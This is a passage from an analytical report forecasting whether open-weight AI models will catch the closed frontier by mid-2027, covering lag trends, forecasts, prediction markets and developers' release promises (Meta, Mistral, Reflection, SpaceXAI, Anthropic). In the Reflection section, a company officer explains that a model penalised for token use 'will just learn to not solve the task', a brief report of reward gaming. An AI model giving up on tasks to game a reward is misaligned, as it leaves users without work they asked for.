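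The lag in months also becomes misleading when the frontier speeds up. It can shrink even as closed models' advantage in task length grows. If *b* suddenly fell to 2.75 while *a* stayed at 3.9, the lag would shrink from 4.4 months to about three over the next three months, because open-weight models would still be catching up with closed models released before the speed-up. Over the same period, the closed models' advantage would grow from 1.74 times to 2.2.

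### Odds of an open-weight model in first place

The most relevant published forecasts come from FutureSearch, a forecasting service that apparently used an AI tool to produce them in mid-2026. It gave a roughly 35–45% chance that an open-weight model would reach first place on a major aggregate leaderboard at any point in 2027, and a 13% chance that one would be the single top-ranked model for at least 25% of days that year. Those 91 days need not be consecutive, and a day on which models tie for first counts as half.

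These numbers are reasonably consistent. FutureSearch cites a median of about seven weeks before a rival displaces a leading model. If leaders lost their place at a constant rate, about 28% of leads would last at least 91 days, and 28% of 40% is 11%. Several shorter leads could also add up to 91 days.

The 35–45% estimate is more useful than the 13% for judging whether a match is imminent. If the chance were spread evenly over 2027, it would come to about 16–22% for the period up to early June. Both the estimate and this conversion are rough, and briefly ranking first on one leaderboard is less demanding than equality in real work.

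FutureSearch based its odds on a leaderboard where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was nine points behind Claude Fable 5, so the odds didn't account for later models such as Kimi K3. In early September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader, which would have been a reason to raise the odds. But when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, the gap was 12 points on a revised index.

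On Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet much larger sums, in real money, on which AI model is best. Both settle these bets with the text leaderboard of Arena, where users compare pairs of answers. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for the markets that close on December 31. Kalshi checks which specific model is first at 10 a.m. Eastern Time, and Polymarket checks which company's model is first at noon. Both use the rankings without "style control", a correction for things like the length and formatting of answers.

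On November 24, Polymarket's prices implied a 97.25% chance that Google would lead at the end of November and a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would. That left about 1.3% for all other companies combined, including the Chinese open-weight developers. Google or Anthropic had won each of the 15 monthly markets since August 2025. December's markets had no prices yet.

These markets are weak evidence about openness, because a bet on Google pays out whether or not Google publishes the model's weights. They also depend on a ranking in which a small difference in quality can move a model many places. In mid-2026, FutureSearch found that GLM-5.1, the best explicitly open-weight model on Arena, ranked about 27th. It was only 36 points behind Claude Fable 5, so under the usual Elo formula it should have won about 45% of votes in direct comparisons between the two.

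Some prediction markets cover open-weight models directly, but few people trade in them. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* covers the lag in 2027, defined much as Raschka defines it. In May 2026, its prices implied an expected delay of 9.3 months, an even chance of more than six months, and an 18% chance of no delay. An average of 9.3 months would clearly widen the present gap, but traders had put only 274 units of play money into the market, so I give these odds very little weight.

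Predicting when an open-weight model will beat a particular closed model is different from predicting when one will lead the field. In March, forecasters on Manifold gave a 75% chance that an open-source model would beat Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks before the end of 2026 (*Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*). According to Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 did so in April. Opus 4.5 was no longer the best closed model by then, so the result gave no indication of when an open-weight model would take first place.

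The word "frontier" can be just as ambiguous. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered several years and drew forecasts from 126 people. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the part about 2026. Yet DeepSeek-R1, released nearly three weeks after January 1, 2025, was still 130 days behind on the Progress Index, so the question must have used a looser standard than equality with the best closed model.

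### Reasons to expect a wider gap

The strongest argument that the gap will widen is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from AI, although it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. A company with a better model can start using it to build the next one months before outsiders get access, so an open-weight developer that relies on published models would always be working with an older model.

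This advantage may still be modest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If AI takes over more of the research, having the current best model rather than the best from a few months earlier could matter much more.

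Secrecy would make the advantage last longer. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thought the techniques might help a competitor, though that doesn't prove they would.

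Cloutier and colleagues expect such secrets to leak out eventually, and in each of their eras open-weight models have caught up in half the time they took in the era before. If open-weight developers now need about five months and the trend continues, they would need two and a half months in the next era and five or six weeks in the one after that. The delay would never reach zero, and only in that later era could they copy an advance before OpenAI or Anthropic released another model, at the two companies' recent rate of one every 51 days. Even on this trend, which looks the most favourable to open-weight models, they would stay behind for two more eras unless one of their developers makes the next big advance.

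FutureSearch expects OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to retake first place quickly if they lose it, because they have more computing power and other structural advantages. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power it uses for training. That weakens the simplest version of the argument, in which the richest company extends its lead by training ever larger models. But running thousands of AI research assistants also takes computing power, so a shortage of chips could slow open-weight developers even if they had equally good assistants.

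Companies could also widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, since open-weight developers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. But this forecast applies only to the gap with companies' internal models. The measured gap, which is based on public models, would shrink if companies stopped releasing better ones.

### What trend lines leave out

All these calculations depend on how fast open models catch up, but a leading developer could also close the gap by choosing to release its model's weights, which no value of *a* or *b* can predict. If Anthropic had released the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 on December 3, Dborin's forecast would have come true on the exact day, even though the trend behind it had failed.

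State of AI, an annual report on the industry, includes a prediction whose strong version is that a major frontier developer will release a frontier or near-frontier open-weight model, or commit to releasing one, and explicitly justify this by American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national AI strategy. An ordinary research release doesn't count, and neither does gpt-oss, OpenAI's earlier open-weight model, which was a tier below the frontier. The prediction could come true without a leading model being released, because a near-frontier model or a promise of a release would be enough.

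The trend could also break in the other direction if a developer that has published all its models so far kept its next one closed. The lag would then keep growing even if that developer's research was going better than ever. Extrapolating from past releases means assuming that such a company will keep publishing, so its promises matter as much as its benchmark scores.

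## Meta's promise to publish Muse Spark and what it released

In August 2026 Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In October it published Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had better models, which it kept closed.

### From Llama to a closed Muse Spark

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his best-known case for openness in a 2024 blog post, where he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). Part of his argument was commercial. He said AI would stay so competitive that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models" (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*).

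Zuckerberg also argued that openness was safer. According to TIME, he wrote that open-source software had historically been more secure, and that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to police people who misused open models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Zuckerberg's argument also held only "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models", which would not be true if the best ones stayed closed.

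Meta met that condition with Llama 3.1 405B, which was its most capable model at the time. Anyone could download the weights from the day it came out.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. He still expected to publish some of the company's work, but Engadget thought he was preparing for Meta's most advanced AI to be much less open.

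In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the unit, which rebuilt Meta's AI from scratch over nine months. Muse Spark was closed, as The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported. Meta said only that it might open-source future versions, according to Capital Brief.

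### The August promise

On August 10, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay arguing that very powerful AI should be spread widely so that no company, government or AI system gains too much power over everyone else. In *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner (2026) counted at least 16 references to open source in the essay.

Zuckerberg says little in the essay about what Meta will do with future weights. In a passage on American leadership, he writes that Meta will build leading models, "including open source models", and deliver them to billions of people. Near the end he adds that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He doesn't name a model or a date in either passage. He lists no exceptions, but "some" lets Meta keep any particular model closed. The closest he comes to stating an exception is a passage on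 governance that gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them, but this applies to closed models as well as open ones.

The essay's reasoning also leaves more room for keeping the best models closed than the 2024 post did. Zuckerberg no longer relies on everyone having similar models, and says instead that the people defending against misuse will have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model they can get. That is hard to reconcile with the view that publishing your best model gives away very little.

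Meta made the specific promise in a separate announcement the same day. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reports that Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, and said it would release the weights for "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Wang also promised "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2", according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

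Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model five days earlier, on August 5, and Fortune (2026) described it as the company's most advanced model on the market. Meta was therefore planning to publish the weights of its best public model. That is one of the two requirements for "leader opens", but Meta lacked the other, a place at the public frontier. Lambert later ranked the published version behind Kimi K3, which had trailed the best closed models in July.

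### What Meta published in October

On September 2, 23 days after the promise, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which replaced 1.2 as its best model. Wang called 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta hadn't decided whether to publish 1.3's weights, but it still planned to publish 1.2's. On October 12, it launched two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

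Muse Spark Open came out three days later, 66 days after the promise. It has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion of them for each token, while Muse Glimmer uses all 30 billion of its parameters. Muse Spark Open therefore needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token as Muse Glimmer, despite being 27 times the size.

The main difficulty in running the model is memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. That works if each parameter takes one byte, for a total of 816 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for weights, the model would need 1,632 gigabytes and wouldn't fit.

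The name "Muse Spark Open" has no version number, which caused some confusion. The model came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and scored lower, so many observers suspected that safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it was much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would mean it lost only one point on the Intelligence Index.

He was right about the version, as Meta's engineers confirmed in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta also said the model had met the release thresholds in its safety framework.

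Even one point on an index could decide a close contest. Suppose a developer's new model ties with the best closed one at launch, and the developer then spends two months making the weights safer to publish. If that work lowers the model's score by a point, the open-weight version trails the best closed one even if no rival has released anything in the meantime.

According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open also shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is what the first and usually most expensive stage of training produces, before the developer tunes it for particular kinds of work. The difference between the two models must come from later training, so a well-equipped outside team could in principle bring Muse Spark Open up to the level of 1.3, though it would have to work out how Meta did that later training.

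Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It was the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, and he estimated that it had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese ones. He wrote that without it and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open remained the best American open-weight model for 47 days, until Amazon published Ergo on December 1.

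### The licence

Muse Glimmer has a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0. Muse Spark Open has a licence that Meta wrote itself, the Muse Model License. Meta says this licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay.

Lambert describes the licence's main restrictions. Companies that put the model in their products must display the words "Built with Muse", and all users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta. As he describes it, this limit counts revenue from the whole business, so it can apply to companies that earn nothing from the model itself. A supermarket chain with monthly sales of $500 million would need Meta's agreement to use Muse Spark Open in a free chatbot for shoppers, while a start-up that sold $5 million of access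 to the model each month would not. The licence allows internal research and applications.

The restrictions also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open. This is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) notes that he made this argument while the Trump administration was promising to crack down on distillation by Chinese companies.

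In practice the licence may not matter much. No court has tested it. Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Meta had a similar attribution rule for Llama, and almost no one complied. Large, law-abiding companies, the customers Meta would most like to charge, have the most reason to worry about the terms.

### How well Meta kept its promise

| | Promised on August 10 | Published on October 15 |
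|---|---|---|
| Model | "A version of" Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training |
| Timing | In the coming weeks | Nine and a half weeks later |
| What outsiders get | Open weights | All the weights, under a licence with a revenue limit |
| Place among Meta's models | Best on the market | Behind Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |

Meta kept the promise as it had worded it. It published the full weights of the model it had named, though it had promised only "a version of" the model, so these could differ from the weights behind its own service. The release took nine and a half weeks, which is longer than "the coming weeks" suggests, but Meta had set no deadline. By comparison, Moonshot gave an exact date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and published them 12 days after launching the model.

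However, the delay made the promise less valuable. In August, Meta seemed likely to release the weights of its best model, but by October it had replaced that model twice. Meta probably knew in August that this would happen, since 1.3 was three weeks away.

Two days after Meta made the promise, Mike Masnick warned readers not to trust it. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he agrees with nearly everything Zuckerberg says about open-weight models but calls him the last person to rely on for them. He argues that Facebook helped turn an open web into a closed one and sued a company that tried to build on top of Facebook. In his view, Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentrated power only when Meta was losing the AI race, and the company's support for openness is almost always about its market position.

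If Masnick is right, Meta should become less open as it catches up. Muse Wonder fits this prediction because it is closed and is the Muse model closest to the frontier. The first Muse Spark is harder to explain, because Meta kept it closed in April, when it was still rebuilding and had good reason to win developers over with an open release. Meta also went ahead with Muse Spark Open three days after launching Muse Wonder, when it no longer needed an open release to get attention. Masnick could reply that competition with Chinese open-weight models is also part of Meta's market position.

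The release can also be seen more favourably. Meta could have stopped at Muse Glimmer if it had wanted only publicity, but it went on to publish a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, after extra work on safety and on making it run well on several companies' chips. Lambert has found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, so Muse Spark Open could become widely used without being the best.

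I'm inclined to accept both accounts, because they describe the same policy. Meta sells its newest models and publishes older or smaller ones. That is a real contribution to open-weight AI, but the published models won't match the frontier unless Meta gets so far ahead that its old models are still as good as everyone else's new ones.

### Will Meta publish Muse Wonder?

Wang has come close to stating this policy outright. He said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports his remarks, citing Bloomberg, and says that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but Wang gave no sign that Muse Wonder would be one.

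Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The August essay goes further and says that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Meta isn't keeping Muse Wonder to itself. It sells access to the model through its developer service and its coding product, and plans to use it in its Muse app. The essay says Meta will make its AI widely available by making it easy to use and as cheap as possible, which doesn't require publishing any weights.

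Meta's own tests suggest that it held back more than benchmark scores would show. *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks that Meta focused on later in training and on tasks that it didn't. Meta varied how much each model reasoned before answering. When the two models scored the same on the first group of tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the second. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger, stronger base model. Muse Spark Open has the same base model as 1.3, so it probably shares 1.3's weakness on unfamiliar tasks, and outsiders can't easily fix that with more tuning. This is Meta's account of its own new product, but it fits the evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests and real work than on familiar benchmarks.

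Meta published Muse Spark 1.2's weights 71 days after launching the model. If it released Muse Wonder's weights after the same interval, they would come out on December 22 and would probably be the best open weights in the world. Lambert judged Muse Wonder to be about level with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the revised Intelligence Index.

Even that would probably not be a match. In October Muse Wonder was already behind Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, which is shorter than a 71-day delay. For "leader opens" to happen at Meta, the company would have to take the lead and then publish the weights almost immediately, as it did with its best Llama model in 2024. Wang's statement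 makes that unlikely by June 2027, and I put the chance at no more than about 3%.

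## What other American and European developers have promised

The start-ups Mistral and Reflection AI promised to publish leading models. Each published a model in October 2026, but neither was near the public frontier. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had a model close to the frontier, but it publishes only old models and missed its last deadline for doing so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models and do not publish those models' weights.

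### Mistral

In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris company Mistral, said that its coming model and later ones would be open-weight. On October 6 Mistral opened a preview of that model, Mistral Large 4, on its own service. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral had set October 27 as the release date for the weights. Until then, developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities would test the model, and Mistral would continue its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

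*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face by October 29, two days after the planned date and 23 days after the preview. Meta had taken 71 days to publish Muse Spark 1.2.

Mistral's wait also did less harm than Meta's, during which Muse Spark 1.2 stopped being Meta's best model. Large 4 improved from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 during its preview, and it was still Mistral's flagship when the weights came out.

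Mistral also made a general promise in the announcement: "We're committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". The promise has no deadline, but unlike Zuckerberg's promise of "some" open models, it covers the best models Mistral can build.

It doesn't say what people may do with the weights, and Mistral's licences have changed from one flagship to the next. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* noted in 2024 that the licence for that model's weights covered only research and non-commercial use, so businesses had to pay for Mistral's service. heise online's *Mistral 3* reported that the next flagship, Large 3, had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Franzen expected a custom licence for Large 4. So a company that built a product on Large 3 couldn't count on getting the same terms for the next model.

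The bigger problem is that Large 4 is far from the frontier. In mid-October, Lambert reported that the preview scored 38 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index that month with 58. In *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, Deutscher (2026) found the preview well behind models such as GPT-6 Astra on the most popular coding benchmarks, but slightly better than Astra at finding objects in images.

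Three more weeks of training improved Mistral's Large 4, but Mistral's own evidence still shows it well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at coding. The company Surge had graders compare code without knowing which model had written it. They preferred Large 4's code to that of three Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3, but chose Claude Opus 5.5's code over Large 4's in 78% of comparisons.

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It scored one point higher than GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and led open-weight models on that benchmark for six days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored much higher.

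According to Stanciuc, Mistral also says that Large 4 is the strongest open model for cyber defence. Large 4 tied for first among the open-weight models Mistral compared on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and fix real memory bugs. But on the wider Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis, Mistral's chart shows Large 4 scoring 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%.

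Mistral has far less computing power than the leading developers. Franzen reports that it trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Musk's company used about 200,000 chips for Grok 3, which it unveiled in February 2025. The difference in computing power is smaller than the chip counts suggest, because Mistral's chips are newer and faster, but Grok 3 is two years of progress behind today's leading models. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models would follow and that the company was expanding its training capacity, but he gave no date. Mistral seems unlikely to close such a large gap by June 2027.

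### Reflection AI

In October 2025, the American start-up Reflection AI announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion to build "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". It said it had found a business model that would let it keep "building and releasing frontier models sustainably". The announcement didn't name a model or give a date. The company promised to assess each model's capabilities and risks before release, but didn't say what result would stop a release.

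Openness is central to how Reflection describes itself. When the company unveiled its first model, Beam, its chief executive, Misha Laskin, said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). This is a statement of principle and doesn't commit Reflection to any particular release, but having told investors and customers this, the company would find it awkward to keep its next model closed.

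According to FutureSearch, Reflection had been saying since February 2026 that its model would come "later this year", and its chief technology officer repeated this in July. In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for the release was January 25, 2027, with an 80% interval from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. Reflection unveiled Beam on October 5 and published the weights on October 16, at the start of that interval. FutureSearch had forecast a later date partly because Reflection had repeated the same vague guidance for months, and it was too sceptical in this case.

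It is less clear whether Beam is the model Reflection promised. FutureSearch says the July guidance was about a flagship. But according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Reflection presents Beam as a "workhorse", a mid-sized model for everyday coding and agent work. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

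Reflection designed Beam to be cheap to use rather than to get the highest scores. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. In Marshall's example, one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, for a total of 3 cents. A second model costs twice as much per token but uses only 10,000, for a total of 2 cents.

To make Beam economical in this way, Reflection penalised it for using unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Ioannis Antonoglou, the chief technology officer, told Marshall that a model trained naively "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer tokens than working. He said a very large amount of training teaches the model to both solve the task and be brief. Reflection ran more than 100 million practice attempts over four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia chips.

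Beam isn't close to the frontier, though it may be good value. Beam's and Muse Spark Open's published scores on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench are below those of the best Chinese models. On version 4.0, Beam gets 3% in the chart that Mistral published with Large 4. Mistral is a competitor and chose which tests to show, though it attributes these figures to Artificial Analysis' index.

Still, Reflection has done what it said it would do in 2026, and it used the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the revenue limits in Meta's licence. A larger model is reportedly due in early 2027, which would be within the six months that count as imminent in this report. To match the frontier only a few months after Beam, that model would have to overtake every closed model and every Chinese open-weight model.

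A new owner could also change Reflection's policy, since the promise came from its founders. FutureSearch notes reports from October that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy it. Nvidia publicly supports open-weight models, so it would have little obvious reason to keep Reflection's closed.

### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI changed its name from xAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX. It published the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* quotes Musk's post announcing the second release. He wrote that Grok 2.5 "was our best model last year" and that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months."

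Six months from Musk's pledge in late August 2025 was late February 2026. On February 8, someone asked him about making Grok 3 openly available, and he replied "Yes". This only repeated the August pledge, although TechBriefly (2026) reported that it fulfilled it.

The deadline passed without a release. In late July 2026, about five months later, Grok 3 was still available only through SpaceXAI's own services, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. That page summarizes a Reddit discussion, so it is a weak source, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a model's weights, and Reddit users who wanted to download Grok 3 would have noticed a release.

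After criticism of how Grok handled users' code, Musk also promised that month to publish the entire codebase of X, his social network (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*). The two promises are easy to confuse, but X's codebase would show how the website works, and nobody could use it to run Grok.

Grok 2.5 also came with restrictions. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes a custom licence that limits commercial products derived from the model.

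Even if Musk had kept his promise about Grok 3, the open release would not have matched the frontier. The model came out in February 2025, so its weights would have been a year old when he published them. At the frontier's recent pace, a model that led Epoch AI's index at launch would be about 14 points behind a year later.

The delay matters because SpaceXAI's newer models are much better. In August 2026 the company launched Grok 4.6 as a paid service. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the then-current version of the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Claude Fable 5. If SpaceXAI had published the weights at launch, an open-weight model would have been only one point behind the best closed model on that index.

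If SpaceXAI instead waited a year, as it planned to with Grok 3, it would publish Grok 4.6 in August 2027, after the six-month window closes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already released better models by November 2026. SpaceXAI also launched Grok 4.6 only a month after its previous flagship, so even a six-month delay could leave the published model several versions out of date.

For "leader opens" to happen at SpaceXAI, the company would have to regain the lead and stop limiting its releases to superseded models. Musk could change that practice at any time, since he has changed course abruptly before. But the missed deadline suggests that publishing weights is a low priority for the company, even when the model is old and giving it away should cost little.

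### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google each release some models with open weights but keep their strongest ones closed. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first models with public weights since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had worried that the company was on the "wrong side of history" on openness. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI still kept its most valuable technology secret.

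Google publishes a family of open-weight models named Gemma and sells access to Gemini. The Gemma 4 model in one of Mistral's safety comparisons has 31 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Large 4. It is useful because it is small enough to run on modest hardware, but it isn't Google's leading model.

A developer that promised to continue either series would be committing to a frontier release only if it also promised to release its flagship model or set a limit on how far the open model could lag behind the flagship.

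OpenAI and Anthropic both made public statements about open-weight models in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies shared a cautious position. Within days, though, OpenAI and Google had signed an industry letter urging the American government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), which adds that all three companies still depend on closed models.

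OpenAI's two positions don't necessarily conflict. A company can think powerful open-weight models need careful scrutiny and still oppose restrictions on the whole category. It can also defend everyone's right to publish weights without intending to publish its own. The letter therefore gives very little indication of whether OpenAI will release the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra or Google those of Gemini 4.

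### Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft

Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all had large businesses before they began making language models, so they depend less on selling access to them. Of the three, Amazon has the most impressive recent open release, Ergo. Raschka's model gallery lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion in use at a time, which makes it slightly larger than Mistral Large 4. On December 3, Ergo was 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index and 45 behind Claude Fable 5.2.

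Amazon's release of Ergo shows that a big American company can publish a serious open-weight model, but it doesn't commit Amazon to publishing its next one. In mid-October Lambert had heard rumours of several more strong American open-weight models, possibly including Ergo, from organisations he didn't name.

Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use and publishes its own open-weight models under the name Nemotron. When Reflection launched Beam, it included Nemotron 3 Ultra among the rivals it compared Beam with. Nvidia has campaigned for openness more visibly than any other large American company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter, which Nvidia published on its website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

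Microsoft signed the letter too, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's record of Nemotron releases is better evidence of what it will do next than the letter is. Neither makes a frontier release likely by June, because Nvidia would also need a model as good as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal to sign led some people to accuse it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website on July 27, 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that "Open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". He said they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and benefit businesses, developers and researchers.

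Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that a ban on open weights wouldn't help with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army.

He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. For these risks, he does think open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, because developers can't withdraw them and can barely monitor their use. But he points out that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't prevent such attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

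Amodei would instead require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well.

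The statement doesn't promise to publish the weights of any Claude model. Under its argument, Anthropic could still publish an old or small model that tests had shown to be harmless, which would be an easy way to show that Amodei means what he says about a public good. The newest and most capable Claude is the most likely to fail the condition he sets, because greater general ability tends to bring greater ability in hacking and biology.

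Amodei leaves open the possibility that this will change. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training strategies as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods worked well enough, a developer might be able to publish a very capable model without its most dangerous abilities. He doesn't say that Anthropic would then publish one, and it would still have a commercial reason not to.

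Critics distrust the safety argument because of that commercial interest. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others say that heavy scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies. I think Amodei's position is coherent whatever his motives, and his point about withdrawal is true. His motives hardly matter for predicting what Anthropic will do, because its safety concerns and its business both favour keeping the best Claude closed.

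### Promises and the public frontier

The table puts the firmest commitments first.

| Developer | Firmest statement about weights | Outcome | Its best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 4 on October 27, 2026, and a general promise to release its models openly | Published by October 29 | Open, well behind the frontier |
| Reflection AI | A first open model by the end of 2026 | Beam published on October 16 | Open, well behind the frontier |
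| SpaceXAI | Grok 3 "in about 6 months" (August 2025) | Missed, still unpublished in late July 2026 | Closed, close to the frontier in August |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed a letter against restricting open weights (July 2026) | No promise to keep | Closed, at the frontier |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban (July 2026) | No promise to keep | Closed, at the frontier |

As of early December 2026, no developer at the public frontier appears to have committed to releasing the weights of its current best model. The firmest promises come from companies that are still trying to catch up. Mistral and Reflection have little to lose by releasing their weights, since few customers would pay frontier prices for a weaker model, so their good records so far are limited evidence of what they would do if they took the lead.

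The lack of a promise from OpenAI or Google is weaker evidence against a release than a refusal would be. Either company could release its flagship model with open weights without announcing it months ahead, and a developer that wanted to surprise its rivals would have good reason to say nothing. But such a release would reverse how both companies make money. Moonshot, in China, is the closest to the frontier among developers that already publish their strongest models.

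## What Chinese developers have promised and published

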